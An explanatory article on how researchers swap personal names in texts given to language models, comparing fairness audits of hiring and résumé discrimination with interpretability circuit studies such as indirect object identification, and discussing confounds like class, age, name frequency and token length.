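# Name substitution in fairness audits and circuit studies of language models

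## What is a name swap, and what are the two fields using it for?

A name swap replaces one personal name in a text with another and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers give both versions to a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and compare the results. Fairness auditors do this to find out whether a model treats people differently by race or gender. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model computes its answers, do it to find which of the model's internal parts carry out a particular task.

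Suppose an auditor asks a model to rate an applicant for a sales job whose résumé is headed "Emily Walsh", then changes the heading to "Lakisha Washington" and asks again. The schools, employers and dates stay the same, so if the rating drops, the name caused the drop. This is a name audit, a test that compares decisions on texts that differ only in the name. A real application may repeat the name in several documents, and the auditor has to change it in all of them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) replaced each applicant's name throughout the application materials.

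An interpretability researcher might start from the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". The task goes by the name of indirect object identification, or IOI. There are several ways to swap the names here, and they do different things:

- "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to" should end in "Alice". The answer is a new word, but the reasoning that leads to it is the same.
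- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" should end in "John". Only one name has changed, and the right answer has flipped.
- "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to" has no single right answer, because no name occurs twice.

The résumé swap is older than language models. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) used the names Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, for which they sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. They built on British experiments going back at least to 1970. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) applied the method to ChatGPT instead of human recruiters, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) still draws some of its names from the 2004 lists. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the IOI task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Their methods build on *Causal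 Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), whose case study was gender bias. The words swapped in that study were not always names. According to the survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023), one intervention changed "nurse" to "man".

### What happens inside the model

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary that are often a word or part of a word. Many common names are a single token, while rarer names are often split into several. For example, a tokenizer may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee" (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026, *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*). The number of tokens in a name is its token length, which depends on the model as well as the name because different models use different tokenizers.

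The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result back in. Attention heads do part of this work by moving information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Without them, no information about "Mary", near the start of the sentence, could reach the end, where the model predicts the next word. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model in which Wang and colleagues studied IOI, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It is very small by present standards, which is much of its appeal for this kind of work.

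After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The relative probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. If the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by *d*, then "Mary" is *e*^*d* times as probable, so a gap of 3 makes it about twenty times as probable. IOI researchers usually measure this gap, the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, and call it the logit difference.

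Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt, and a researcher with access to the model can overwrite them. Activation patching means copying some activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) sets out the procedure. For the sentences above, a researcher would run the model on the version in which Mary gives the drink and save the output of every attention head. They would then run it on the version in which John gives the drink, replace one head's output with the saved output from that head, and check whether the logit difference moves from "Mary" towards "John". They would repeat this for each of the other 143 heads. The heads that shift the logit difference this way are candidates for the circuit, the subset of the model's components that researchers propose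 as the mechanism for the task.

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English and need a name at the end, so a head that handles either of those facts would have much the same output in both runs, and copying it across would change almost nothing. The choice of names therefore partly determines what the experiment can detect. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) go further in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and say that the second prompt largely defines the task. They point out that if the researcher replaces a name with a random one, the model's task becomes preferring the right name to a random name, which is different from producing the right name.

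### The same subtraction in both fields

Write *Y*(*n*) for the model's output when the name in the text is *n* and everything else stays put. The effect of a swap is then

*Y*(*n*₁) − *Y*(*n*₂).

In a name audit, *Y* might be a rating out of 100 or the probability that the model recommends an interview. In a circuit study, *Y* is usually the logit difference, and *n* stands for all the names in the sentence, in order. A single résumé or sentence is weak evidence, so researchers average over many.

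Patching breaks this effect down by component. Let *M* be one component, say an attention head, and write *Y*(*n*₁, *M*(*n*₂)) for the output when the model reads *n*₁ but *M* has the value it would have had under *n*₂. The difference *Y*(*n*₁) − *Y*(*n*₁, *M*(*n*₂)) measures how much the output depends on *M*'s contribution. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this notation and shows that these differences need not add up to the effect of patching all the components together, because one head's contribution can depend on the state of the others. An auditor needs only the overall effect of the name swap and can therefore test a commercial model through its text interface, whereas patching requires access to the model's internals.

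Language models are unusually good subjects for name swaps. A human recruiter who receives the same résumé under two names may notice, which is one reason Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to résumés at random and compared averages across employers. A model that starts every conversation afresh has no memory of the first version, so the auditor can observe both *Y*(*n*₁) and *Y*(*n*₂) on the same résumé, an advantage that *Computer says 'no'* also notes. There is then little doubt that the name caused any difference between the two, but it remains unclear which feature of the name was responsible.

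### A name as a bundle

At least five features are candidates:

- *g*, the group signal: what the name suggests about race, ethnicity, origin or gender
- *c*, the class signal: what it suggests about education, income and family background
- *f*, name frequency: how often the name occurs in the text on which the model was trained
- *t*, token length
- *k*, associations with known people who bear the name

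The list is not complete. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, mention nationality, religion and age as further things that a first name may give away. But five are enough to show the problem. If the output depends on the name through these features, then *Y*(*n*) = *F*(*g*, *c*, *f*, *t*, *k*) for some function *F*, and a swap measures

*F*(*g*₁, *c*₁, *f*₁, *t*₁, *k*₁) − *F*(*g*₂, *c*₂, *f*₂, *t*₂, *k*₂).

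An auditor who wants the effect of the group signal alone is after something else:

*F*(*g*₁, *c*, *f*, *t*, *k*) − *F*(*g*₂, *c*, *f*, *t*, *k*).

The two agree if the other four features are the same for both names or have no effect on the output. Information equivalence is the similar assumption that the two names differ, to whoever reads them, only in the trait under study. A confound is a feature that breaks this assumption because it varies with the group signal and could itself produce the observed effect.

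If the rating falls by 4 points when Emily becomes Lakisha, the group signal might account for all 4 points, or for only 1, with the rest coming from class and frequency. The group signal might even raise the rating slightly while the other features lower it by more. One pair of names gives one equation with five unknowns, even if the effects simply add. More pairs help only to the extent that the features vary independently across names, but An and Rudinger report that race, ethnicity and gender are strongly correlated with both frequency and token length.

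Replacing Emily with Emilee may double the number of tokens and lowers the name's frequency, even though both names suggest much the same group to a human reader. As Nayeem and Rafiei put it, "matched names are not necessarily matched inputs".

### Whether a name is part of race or a signal of it

In this debate, the word "bundle" originally applied to race, not names. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, proposed that researchers treat race as a collection of elements, some of which an experiment can change. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects that if a name were just one of the sticks, it would be unclear why experimenters choose names so carefully for what employers will infer from them about race. On Weinberger's account, the name is a signal. Without changing anyone's race, the experimenter sets the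 signal to the value it would have had if the applicant's race had been different, and observes the outcome. A gap in callbacks is then evidence of racial discrimination if there is a good argument that the names differ only in what they convey about race, which is information equivalence again.

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) start from the view that race is socially constructed, so that appearance, ancestry, social position and perhaps names make up a person's race. They treat race as a higher-level description of these attributes, much as "red" is a higher-level description of crimson and scarlet. A résumé experiment then relies on the assumption that changing the applicant's race would alter the chance of an interview by as much as changing the name on the résumé does. Whether this is true depends on how race relates to the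 attributes that make it up, and they want experimenters to state their assumptions about that relationship.

If class is separate from race, an auditor should match names on the class they signal. But if social position is part of what race is, as some of the theories that Mossé and colleagues discuss maintain, matching on class removes part of what the auditor set out to measure. The auditor has to choose which comparison counts as discrimination. Two careful auditors could choose differently, and more data would not resolve their disagreement.

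### Treatment in one field, label in the other

A name audit needs names that signal a group and, ideally, nothing else that matters to the outcome, while a circuit study of IOI needs names that are as interchangeable as *x* and *y*. Wang and colleagues give a simple rule that solves the task: find the names in the sentence, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The rule doesn't depend on which names are used. If the model works roughly this way, the logit difference for Mary, John, John should be about the same as for Alice, Bob, Bob. It should change only when the pattern of repetition changes, regardless of what "Mary" suggests about gender, age or religion.

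Fairness auditors test the hypothesis that *Y*(*n*₁) = *Y*(*n*₂), and a model that violates it may be discriminating. Circuit researchers treat the same equation more like a premise, at least when the pattern of repetition stays fixed.

| Feature | In a name audit | In an IOI circuit study |
|---|---|---|
| Group signal | The treatment | A nuisance |
| Class signal | A confound, or on some views part of the treatment | A nuisance |
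| Name frequency | A confound | A nuisance |
| Token length | A confound | Must match, so that positions line up |
| Known people with the name | A confound | A nuisance |
| Which places in the sentence share a name | Same in both versions | Often the treatment |

Token length has its own entry in the last column because patching usually copies an activation from one position in the first prompt to the same position in the second. If a two-token "Emilee" replaces a one-token "Emily", every later word shifts by one position, and the copied values land on the wrong words. Wang and colleagues therefore used only one-token names, and Mueller and colleagues checked the token length of theirs in every model they tested. This precaution is sensible, but it can also select names by the race or gender that an auditor wants to study. In the American voter data that An and Rudinger analysed, White names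 and male names were more likely than others to be a single token.

Neither field's requirement suits every question. An and Rudinger give the example of asking what year Adam Smith was born and what year Bessie Smith was born. The model should use each name's association with a known person here. The answers are 1723 and 1894, so a model whose answer stayed the same after the swap would be wrong.

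## What does a name tell a human reader besides race and gender?

Long before anyone tried a name audit on a language model, social scientists faced the problem that a name can signal several traits at once. For about twenty years, researchers have argued over what employers, landlords and politicians infer from a name and whether those inferences affect their decisions. Much of the argument goes back to Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment.

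### The résumé experiment and its check on class

Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for jobs in sales, customer service and office work. They usually sent each employer two stronger résumés and two weaker ones, and within each pair they randomly gave one applicant a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for first names far more common in one group than in the other. They then asked thirty people in public places around Chicago about each name and dropped the names that people could not readily identify as Black or White, including Jerome and Maurice, although both were distinctively Black in the birth records.

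Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. Eight extra years of work experience would raise the callback rate by about as much as this gap of 3.2 percentage points. A stronger résumé raised the rate for White names from 8.5% to nearly 11%, but for Black names only from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase that could be due to chance.

A name like Tyrone or Latoya may also suggest a poor family, and employers might have been reacting to that. Bertrand and Mullainathan had assigned home addresses at random, which gave them one way to check. Applicants from better-educated areas received more callbacks, about half a percentage point more for every ten-point rise in the share of residents with a college education. If employers passed over Lakisha because they took her for poor, a good address should have helped her more than it helped Emily, but Bertrand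 and Mullainathan found no clear sign that it did.

They also compared names within each group. They used birth records to find what share of the mothers who chose each name had finished high school. Babies called Kenya or Jamal had much better-educated mothers than babies called Latonya or Leroy, so if class explained the gap, applicants named Jamal should have received more callbacks than those named Leroy. But callbacks and mothers' education were negatively correlated in all four groups (Black and White, women and men), though not clearly in any of them.

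The comparison within groups is weaker evidence than it looks. Each male name went out on only about 70 résumés. At the average rate for Black names, that makes four or five callbacks, and chance would typically move the count by about two in either direction, which could easily hide a real difference between Jamal and Leroy. Even with more data, the comparison would miss a class effect that was the same for every Black name. If employers associated all Black-sounding names equally with poverty and marked applicants down only for poverty, callbacks would fall equally for all those names. The correlation within the group would be zero even though class explained the entire gap. Birth records also describe the actual people who have a name, who may differ from what an employer assumes about them.

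### Information equivalence and excludability

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, put information equivalence into formal terms. Let *Z* be the version of the text that a reader sees, *D* the belief that the researcher wants to change (here, the applicant's race), *B* the reader's beliefs about everything else in the background, and *Y* the reader's response. The assumption is then that

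*B*ᵢ(*Z* = 1) = *B*ᵢ(*Z* = 0) for every reader *i*.

For the résumés, this means an employer would hold the same background beliefs about the applicant whether the name was "Lakisha Washington" or "Emily Walsh".

Excludability is the assumption that *Z* affects *Y* only through *D*. Butler and Homola (2017), in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, explain why it is a weaker assumption than information equivalence when the treatment is a name. A politician may well believe that DeAndre is less likely than Luke to donate money. If that belief doesn't influence whether the politician answers an email, information equivalence fails but excludability holds, and the difference in replies still measures a response to race.

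Dafoe and colleagues expect information equivalence to fail often, because readers who learn one fact tend to revise their beliefs about other facts that usually accompany it in the real world. In their main experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. In the version with the least detail, people who read that the country was a democracy thought it more likely to be rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States, although the text mentioned none of this. Questions about beliefs that the manipulation should not change are called placebo tests.

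They also ran a placebo test on names, using a fictitious welfare applicant called, for example, Emily or Latoya. Extra details about an applicant mostly even out beliefs about the things those details mention. Some readers saw an assessment of the applicant as a worker, either "Poor" or "Excellent", and this made their beliefs about Emily and Latoya more similar on matters such as work experience and criminal convictions. Their beliefs still differed on whether the applicant had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child.

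### What people infer from a name

*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) provides the largest body of evidence on class. It reports five surveys with 11,530 respondents and 1,000 combinations of first and last names. Three of the surveys asked people to guess the education and income of someone with a given name, and a fourth asked about social class. Respondents guessed the highest education and income for White and Asian names, followed by Black names and then Hispanic names. The order was the same in the social class survey, which had no Asian names. Respondents placed a few Black names above the middle class and a few White names below it, but the bulk of the two groups overlapped little.

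In the remaining survey, 1,858 people read one sentence about a named person's education and then judged the person's class. When the person had a high school degree or a bachelor's degree from a state school, people still rated Black names as lower class than White names. An Ivy League degree narrowed the gap considerably but didn't close it. So an auditor can't assume that the education section of a résumé cancels what the name suggests about class. But the surveys asked people directly about class. Crabtree and colleagues point out that a hiring manager gets no such prompt and may never form an opinion about an applicant's class.

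Class also affects whether readers recognise the race that a name is meant to signal. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, used New York birth records to choose names given by mothers of similar race but different education. For both DaQuan and Jabari, about 92% of the mothers were Black, but only 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had been to college, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari. Gaddis then asked 7,881 people what race or ethnicity they associated with each name.

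| Mothers' education, compared with other names of the same race | Black names read as Black | White names read as White |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 91.8% | 64.0% |
| Middle half | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Highest quarter | 59.5% | 75.7% |

(The figures for White names include versions with Black or Hispanic surnames, which pull them down.)

An auditor who picks the names whose race people recognise most reliably will therefore tend to choose Black names from less-educated mothers and White names from better-educated ones, which makes the class difference larger. Matching the names on class means using more Black names like Nia, which many readers do not take to be Black. This conflict between signalling race clearly and keeping class equal seems to arise from American naming habits, or at least from how Americans perceive them. In *What Race Is Lacey?* (Barlow and Lahey, 2018), student raters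 were four times as likely to call a White name Black if they thought the mother was uneducated.

Surnames matter as well. When Gaddis gave White first names a Black surname, 68% of answers still classed the person as White. This may help explain a disagreement between three audits of for-profit college credentials, which different teams ran at about the same time and in many of the same cities. The audit that found no racial discrimination gave its Black applicants generic or White first names with Black surnames, so perhaps many employers did not notice that the applicants were supposed to be Black. Crabtree and Chykina (2018), in *Last Name Selection in Audit Studies*, showed that the probability that a person with a given surname is of a given race varies considerably with the local population, more so for some surnames than for others.

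Hispanic names can suggest that a person is an immigrant. Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, collected about 65 ratings for each of twelve men's names. Only 52% of raters thought Michael Gonzalez was a natural-born citizen, compared with 90% for Daniel Schmitz. They had given their Hispanic characters English first names to weaken this inference. When José replaced Joe, the share of raters who thought the person was not a citizen rose by about 19 percentage points.

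Their class ratings show how much can depend on the choice of individual names. About 45% of raters thought Jamal Gaines was working class, compared with 20% for Tyreke Brown and 17% for Nicholas Smith. An auditor using one Black name and one White name could therefore get a large class difference (Gaines and Smith) or almost none (Brown and Smith).

Names also suggest age. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, had 830 people rate 228 first names, and their average guesses ran from 16 years for Cayden to 66 for Deloris. The set included all 36 first names from the 2004 résumé experiment, and the Black names among them sounded significantly younger than the White ones. The gap again depends on the pair, since people guessed 39 for Greg and 30 for Jamal, but about 32 for both Emily and Lakisha. Leroy was the only one of the 228 names that people thought both clearly more likely to be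 Black than White and over 40, so an auditor who wants to study older Black applicants will probably need another cue for age.

Johfre found that names signal class only weakly, which seems to conflict with the surveys by Crabtree and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Johfre asked raters how much education the person's parents had probably had, and did not choose names to vary in class. Raters' answers about parents' education still closely followed their answers about race (a correlation of 0.67, with names seen as Whiter suggesting more education). The findings differ mainly in the size of the class signal, and less in its direction.

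### Do readers act on what they infer?

Given the surveys, information equivalence probably does not hold for the usual name lists. Excludability could still hold, because people may form an impression from a name without acting on it. Researchers have to observe a decision to test that, and two studies of American state legislators reached opposite conclusions.

In October 2018, Landgrave and Weller emailed 4,460 legislators to ask for help registering to vote, signing each email with one of their twelve names. They then compared each name's reply rate with how their raters had perceived it. For every ten-point rise in the share of raters who saw a name as low in status, the reply rate was about 2.9 percentage points lower. When they included perceived race, class, gender and migrant status in the same model, the estimate for class stayed about the same (coefficient −0.300, standard error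 0.150). The estimate for being perceived as Black was close to zero, while names perceived as Hispanic still received fewer replies. Their published article reports that perceived low status was associated with reply rates within each racial category as well as across them.

Taken at face value, this would mean that the legislators were responding to class more than to Blackness. But the thousands of emails used only twelve names, so there were only twelve values of perceived class. With four names per group, it is hard to separate the effects of five perceived traits. If Jamal Gaines received few replies for some reason peculiar to that name, this could easily have looked like an effect of class. The raters were also members of the public recruited online, because the legislators Landgrave and Weller tried to question were unwilling to answer explicitly racial questions.

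Butler and Homola used many more names. They reanalysed a 2010 experiment in which state legislators received 6,951 emails under 123 names (46 White, 42 Latino and 35 Black), and White legislators replied more often to White names. From a commercial voter database, they took the records of almost 9.3 million people who shared a first name with one of the emails' fictitious senders. They then calculated each name's score for political resources (income, education, housing and voter turnout) and the share of its bearers who supported each party. If White legislators ignored DeAndre because they expected him to be poor or to vote for the other party, then within each racial group, names whose bearers were richer or more likely to support the legislator's party should have received more replies.

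None of the fifteen correlations within groups was statistically significant, and their average size was about 0.1, compared with 0.33 for the correlation between replies and race. Adding political resources and party to the main analysis did not remove the penalties for Black and Latino names. Butler and Homola took these results as support for excludability, at least for the traits that matter most in politics.

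Both sets of results can be right, because the two teams measured different things. Butler and Homola used facts about the people who bear each name, and Landgrave and Weller used what strangers assume about them. These can differ widely. For age, Johfre found names that people judged to be decades younger than birth records imply. A comparison based on actual incomes would not detect a legislator who ignores an email from someone who merely sounds poor. And if a legislator assumes that everyone with a Black-sounding name is equally poor, comparing Black names with each other will show no effect of assumed poverty, just as in the comparison of Jamal with Leroy.

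Butler and Homola's test also had limited statistical power. With 35 to 46 names in a group, a correlation must reach roughly 0.3 to be distinguishable from chance. Each name went out on only 51 to 66 emails, so the reply rates were noisy, which tends to hide modest correlations. The results still make it unlikely that legislators were using accurate knowledge about the people who bear each name, and especially unlikely that such knowledge had a strong effect. They don't show whether legislators acted on a stereotype about class. The one study here that tested perceived class against replies found that they did, but it used so few names that it needs repeating.

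### Better names, and more of them

Some researchers have measured what names convey before using them. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 last names, and ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim, Gaddis and colleagues, 2023) provides a similar resource. According to its website, *Validated Names Selection*, 4,026 respondents supplied more than 44,000 evaluations of 600 names, covering race, citizenship, income and education. A researcher can look up a Black name and a White name that people associate with similar incomes. Names that match on these human ratings may still differ in token length or frequency.

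Another response is to use many names for each group. Each name may have associations of its own, such as with a singer or a scandal, that raise or lower its callback rate. If these effects are independent, their influence on a group's average shrinks with the square root of the number of names, so going from 9 names to 36 halves it. But averaging does not remove the effect of a feature that most names in the group share. If nearly all the Black names on a list sound working class, adding more names from the same source gives a more precise estimate of the combined effect of race and class.

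It is hard to say how much individual names matter beyond the race and gender they signal. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested the hypothesis that all first names within a race and gender group had the same callback rate, and could reject it only for Black women's names. They warned that a larger sample might have revealed differences in the other groups.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, used a far larger sample, sending more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the biggest U.S. employers, or nearly 800 per employer on average. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the most discriminating fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the lost responses. An oddity in the name list could hardly produce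 this pattern by itself, since a name carries much the same associations at every company. The companies must also differ in some way, possibly in how they respond to class and not only in how they respond to race.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much perceived age might matter. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, the penalty for applicants over forty was 0.6 percentage points. The Black names on the 2004 list sound younger than the White ones. If employers in the 2004 experiment had a similar preference for younger applicants, it would have favoured the Black names, and the gap due to race would have been slightly larger than the one Bertrand and Mullainathan measured.

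Researchers can also keep the names and add facts about the person, such as a parent's occupation, hoping that readers will stop guessing. This doesn't prevent guesses about traits the added facts don't cover. In email experiments, some recipients also never see those facts. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* points out that recipients see the sender's name before they decide whether to open a message, and see everything else only afterwards, so the added facts can't influence anyone who deletes the email unread.

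### Is class a confound at all?

Crabtree and colleagues think researchers could just as reasonably regard the class signal in names as "a feature, not a bug", rather than something to remove, as these remedies do. If a landlord sees a Black name, assumes the applicant is poor and turns the applicant away, that may be one of the ways racial discrimination works. An experimenter who matches names on class and treats the remaining gap as the effect of race has to assume that perceiving someone as Black does not itself cause people to perceive them as lower class. The Ivy League survey gives some reason to doubt this, since people rated Black graduates lower than White graduates with the same degree.

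Sen and Wasow treat race as a bundle of elements. They recommend measuring either the effect of exposure to a racial cue, with whatever comes attached to it, or the effect of one changeable element within a single racial group. An ordinary name audit measures the effect of the cue, while a comparison of Black names that differ in perceived class measures the effect of class among people whom readers take to be Black. Neither design measures an effect of race with every other element removed, and if race is a bundle of elements, it isn't obvious what would be left to measure.

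Dafoe and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in experimental design. In their tests, the most effective remedy was telling readers that the trait had come about by chance. For example, if a company hands out childcare places by lottery, readers can infer little about the company from an employee getting one. They found it difficult to imagine an equivalent for race, because no process assigns people a race at random and independently of their background.

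In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to the whole approach because it requires the two cases to be identical except for race. To meet that requirement, an experimenter has to reduce race to its signs, such as skin colour or a name. But if race is a social category, the social positions and meanings attached to it are part of what it is, and someone who strips them away is no longer studying race. Critics of causal claims about race usually object instead that nobody can manipulate a person's race, but Kohler-Hausmann thinks this misses the real problem, since experimenters can easily manipulate its signs. She concludes that "discrimination" is partly a moral term. Applying it requires an account of what the category is and why it is wrong to treat people in a certain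 way because of it, which a difference in callbacks cannot provide.

Weinberger's view of names as signals offers a partial reply, since an experimenter can change only a signal without reducing race to names. But the reply still relies on information equivalence, and the dispute is over whether an impression of poverty is part of what a name conveys about race. Mossé and colleagues agree with Kohler-Hausmann that race is socially constructed, but they still defend counterfactual comparisons as long as experimenters state their assumptions. This seems right, although it leaves the auditor to choose the comparison.

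### Worse treatment, and race as the reason

Much of the disagreement is easier to handle if one separates the question of whether people with these names are treated worse from the question of whether race alone is the reason. Random assignment of names largely answers the first question, whether employers dislike Black people or imagine that an applicant called Jamal comes from a poor family. In the 2004 experiment, applicants with Black names had to send about 15 résumés to get one callback, while applicants with White names had to send about 10.

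The confounds bear mostly on the reason.

| Possible problem | Are people with these names treated worse? | Is race alone the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Readers infer a lower class | Finding stands | In doubt, unless class counts as part of race |
| Readers infer that the person is a migrant | Finding stands | In doubt, especially for Hispanic names |
| Readers infer a different age | Finding stands | In doubt, and the bias could run either way |
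| Readers miss the racial signal | Finding stands for the names used | The effect of race may be larger than it appears |
| One name has unusual associations | In doubt if the audit has few names and generalises from them | In doubt |

An audit can show whether an employer's decisions disadvantage people called Lakisha and Jamal even if the reason remains quite uncertain. Changing those decisions probably requires a better understanding of the reason, since giving employers more information about applicants' education might help if they are guessing at class but do little if they are not.

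Even a reliable finding about how people are treated applies only to people with names like those in the experiment. In the New York records that Gaddis used, 18.9% of Black children born between 1994 and 2012 had a first name that was more common among Black families than among White ones. The rest had names such as Anthony, Ashley and Joshua, and an employer reading their résumés might not have realized they were Black.

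## How do frequency and tokenization affect how a model treats a name?

Two names that suggest the same race, gender and class to a recruiter can still differ in frequency and in how many tokens a language model splits them into. Both properties are correlated with race and gender in English text, though neither is inherently tied to them.

### How a name becomes one token or several

Tokenizers get their vocabularies from frequency counts. Byte-pair encoding, the method behind GPT-2's tokenizer, starts with single characters (strictly, bytes). It repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a large sample of text and merges that pair into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. GPT-2's designers stopped after 50,000 merges.

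Suppose the sample contains only the names Mary (60 times), Gary (20 times) and Marla (5 times). The first four merges are:

1. "a" and "r" occur together 85 times, more than any other pair, and become "ar".
2. "ar" and "y" occur together 80 times and become "ary".
3. "M" and "ary" occur together 60 times and become "Mary".
4. "G" and "ary" occur together 20 times and become "Gary".

If the process stops there, Mary and Gary are one token each and Marla is four: "M", "ar", "l" and "a". Marla is only one letter longer than Mary, but it is much rarer, so the vocabulary fills up before the process reaches Marla's remaining pairs.

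The model then looks up each token in a table with one row of trainable numbers per token, as the tutorial *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) explains. Mary has its own row, which training can adjust whenever the name occurs. Marla has no row of its own, so the model has to derive the name's meaning from four rows that it also uses for many other words.

Tokenizers can split the same name differently. An and Rudinger give the example of "Nancy", which is one token in BERT, a Google model from 2018, but two tokens, "N" and "ancy", in GPT-2 and in RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. Their handling of spaces probably explains much of this difference. BERT's tokenizer first separates words at spaces, so a preceding space does not change the token count. GPT-2's tokenizer makes a preceding space part of the token. For example, the documentation of the software library MindFormers shows "Hello"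 as token 15496 at the start of a text and token 18435 after a space. "N" and "ancy" contain no space, so they are presumably the split for a name at the start of a text. After a space, the string is " Nancy", which is almost certainly common enough in web text to be a single GPT-2 token.

One résumé can contain the same name in two forms, for example with a space before it in the middle of a sentence and without one at the start of a heading. GPT-2's tokenizer also has no special handling of capital letters, as the web page *bpe blues* points out, so "NANCY" is a third form. Counting tokens in a bare list of names may give the wrong count for names in running text. Hugging Face, whose software many researchers use to run GPT-2, recommended a setting for this tokenizer that inserts a space at the start of the text. The form after a space is also the one that matters for most names in IOI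 prompts, where researchers keep only one-token names.

Capitalization and spacing also have a large effect on whether current tokenizers treat a name as a single token. Nayeem and Rafiei checked 497,583 first names against the tokenizers of twelve models, trying eight combinations of capitals and spaces for each name. In the GPT-5 tokenizer, 13,575 names were a single token in at least one form, but only 6,769 were a single token in the ordinary mid-sentence form, with a capital letter and a preceding space. For DeepSeek-V3.2, they report no single-token names in that form. This is hard to believe for a large modern vocabulary and may result from how the software handled the space.

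### Why token length tracks race and gender

A name occurs less often in text if fewer people have it or if people write less about those who do. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted 3,757 American first names in copies or reconstructions of the text used to train four early models. They assigned each name to the race and gender most common among its bearers. For BERT, which learned from Wikipedia and a collection of books, the results were:

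| Group | Median occurrences of a name in Wikipedia | Share of names that are one token in BERT |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 28,455 | 61.9% |
| Black men | 21,857 | 56.3% |
| Asian men | 10,102 | 33.1% |
| Hispanic men | 8,384 | 32.9% |
| White women | 5,968 | 30.8% |
| Asian women | 5,660 | 21.8% |
| Hispanic women | 3,372 | 12.2% |
| Black women | 1,566 | 8.1% |

The two columns put the groups in the same order. Across individual names, the rank correlation between frequency and being a single token was 0.84 in BERT and at least 0.63 in the other three models. (For GPT-2, Wolfe and Caliskan print a single-token share of 54.1% for Black women's names, the highest of any group. This contradicts their own statement that White men's names come first in every model, and is probably an error.)

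An and Rudinger found the same pattern in voter data covering 5,748 names. Each name had at least 200 bearers, more than half of whom identified with the same racial or ethnic group. With the tokenizer that GPT-2 and RoBERTa use, Asian names also had a fairly high chance of being one token. An and Rudinger suggest that this is because Asian names are short, averaging 4.4 letters compared with about 6.5 for Black and Hispanic names.

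Newer tokenizers have larger vocabularies, but the gaps remain. Nayeem and Rafiei tested twelve tokenizers on 7,469 fairly common names with clear racial and gender associations in Florida's voter register. They found that 64.8% of White men's names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1% of Black women's names. After they adjusted for the name's length and the number of Florida voters who have it, the odds that a Black name was a single token were 0.42 times the odds for a White name, and the odds for a man's name were 3.36 times those for a woman's.

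Some of the remaining gap, perhaps most of it, could still be due to how often the names occur in the text used to build the tokenizer's vocabulary. Voter counts don't measure how often a name appears on the web. If people write more about men than about women, a man's name will appear in text more often than a woman's name with the same number of bearers. The gap therefore doesn't establish that tokenizers disadvantage Black and female names beyond what frequency explains.

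### How token length can imitate racial bias

This correlation can produce a racial gap in a name audit even if the model does not respond to race. Suppose a model scores applicants out of 100 and subtracts 2 points for each extra token in the first name, but otherwise ignores the name. In the auditor's list, 80% of the White names and 40% of the Black names are one token long, and the rest are two. The model then subtracts an average of 0.4 points for White names (20% of 2) and 1.2 points for Black names (60% of 2), so the auditor measures a racial gap of 0.8 points.

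If the auditor compares each name only with names that have the same number of tokens, the gap disappears. Now suppose the model also scores every Black name 0.5 points lower because of the race the name signals.

| Names compared | No group effect: White, Black, gap | Group effect of 0.5: White, Black, gap |
|---|---|---|
| All names | 79.6, 78.8, **0.8** | 79.6, 78.3, **1.3** |
| One-token names | 80, 80, **0** | 80, 79.5, **0.5** |
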